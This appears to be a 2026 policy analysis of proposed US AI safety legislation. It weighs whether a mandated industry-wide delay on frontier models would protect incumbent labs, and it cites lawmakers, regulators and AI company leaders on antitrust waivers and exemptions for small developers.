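The new Congress meets in January, with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. In September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. A new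 bipartisan House caucus on AI safety has only a little over two dozen members. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, the elections and public concern have made safety legislation more likely. A law that delays every developer still looks much less likely than one that requires audits.

### Would a shared delay protect the incumbents?

David Sacks told the companies in September that if they really wanted to slow down, they should do it without asking permission. According to ynet, he said their demand for a regulatory framework that would let them coordinate could look like extorting the public and the political system.

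FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to companies seeking regulation and an antitrust exemption together. In his view, they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

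The companies could gain because a fixed-price test takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, and because a new firm may have to queue behind established ones if the agency has too few testers. OpenAI itself had opposed compulsory approval a few months earlier. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June Altman urged Congress to reject it and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead.

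Trump drew a different conclusion from the same lobbying. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Whether strict rules would come closer to bankrupting the leading companies or protecting their profits depends on the rule. A long delay to new models would cost them far more than a requirement to file reports.

**Exempting small developers.** Supporters of regulation reply that the rules can exempt all but the largest developers. Amodei would apply them only to companies at or near the frontier, and the June draft applied its main requirements to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A delay under such a rule helps challengers at first, because an exempt lab C gains on A and B while they wait.

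C loses this advantage once it reaches the frontier, since it must then pass the same tests as A and B. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules aimed only at labs that can afford large legal teams still let those labs write the rules and keep others out. He also complains, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Congress could give the agency a deadline for each decision so that C didn't wait indefinitely. But an agency short of testers would then have to approve or reject models before it finished testing them.

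The exemption can also weaken the delay, because the one careless company that Amodei fears could be small. A firm that built on downloaded weights might reach dangerous capabilities with revenue still below $500 million. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such a firm, but the firm would then have to pay for the tests that the exemption was meant to spare it.

The objectors have shown that the leading companies have a motive to support a shared delay. Inc. Russia reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist, said Chinese open-weight models could undermine the leading labs' business model. Those labs could profit from rules that held back such competitors, even if the rules made no one safer. But nobody has shown that a shared delay would entrench the leaders, because the United States has never imposed one.

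Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that complying with federal rules should not shield companies from liability for harm. A company seeking protection would normally oppose both positions, so they are evidence against the simplest version of the objection. That evidence is less convincing because Anthropic showed congressional offices a weaker draft bill a few weeks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports the opposite criticism from AI safety experts, who say that his plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

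Supporters have shown that Congress can spare small firms most of the cost, but not that a new firm could start developing frontier AI on fair terms, or that the agency would stay independent of the companies it regulated.

Sacks is right that a lab can slow down without permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so for weeks at a time. Neither could make its rivals wait, and Google kept releasing new models in the autumn. Ferguson's suspicion is strongest when companies want to set the terms of a delay themselves, under an exemption. If Congress legislated the terms, it could make every developer under American law wait without granting the exemption.
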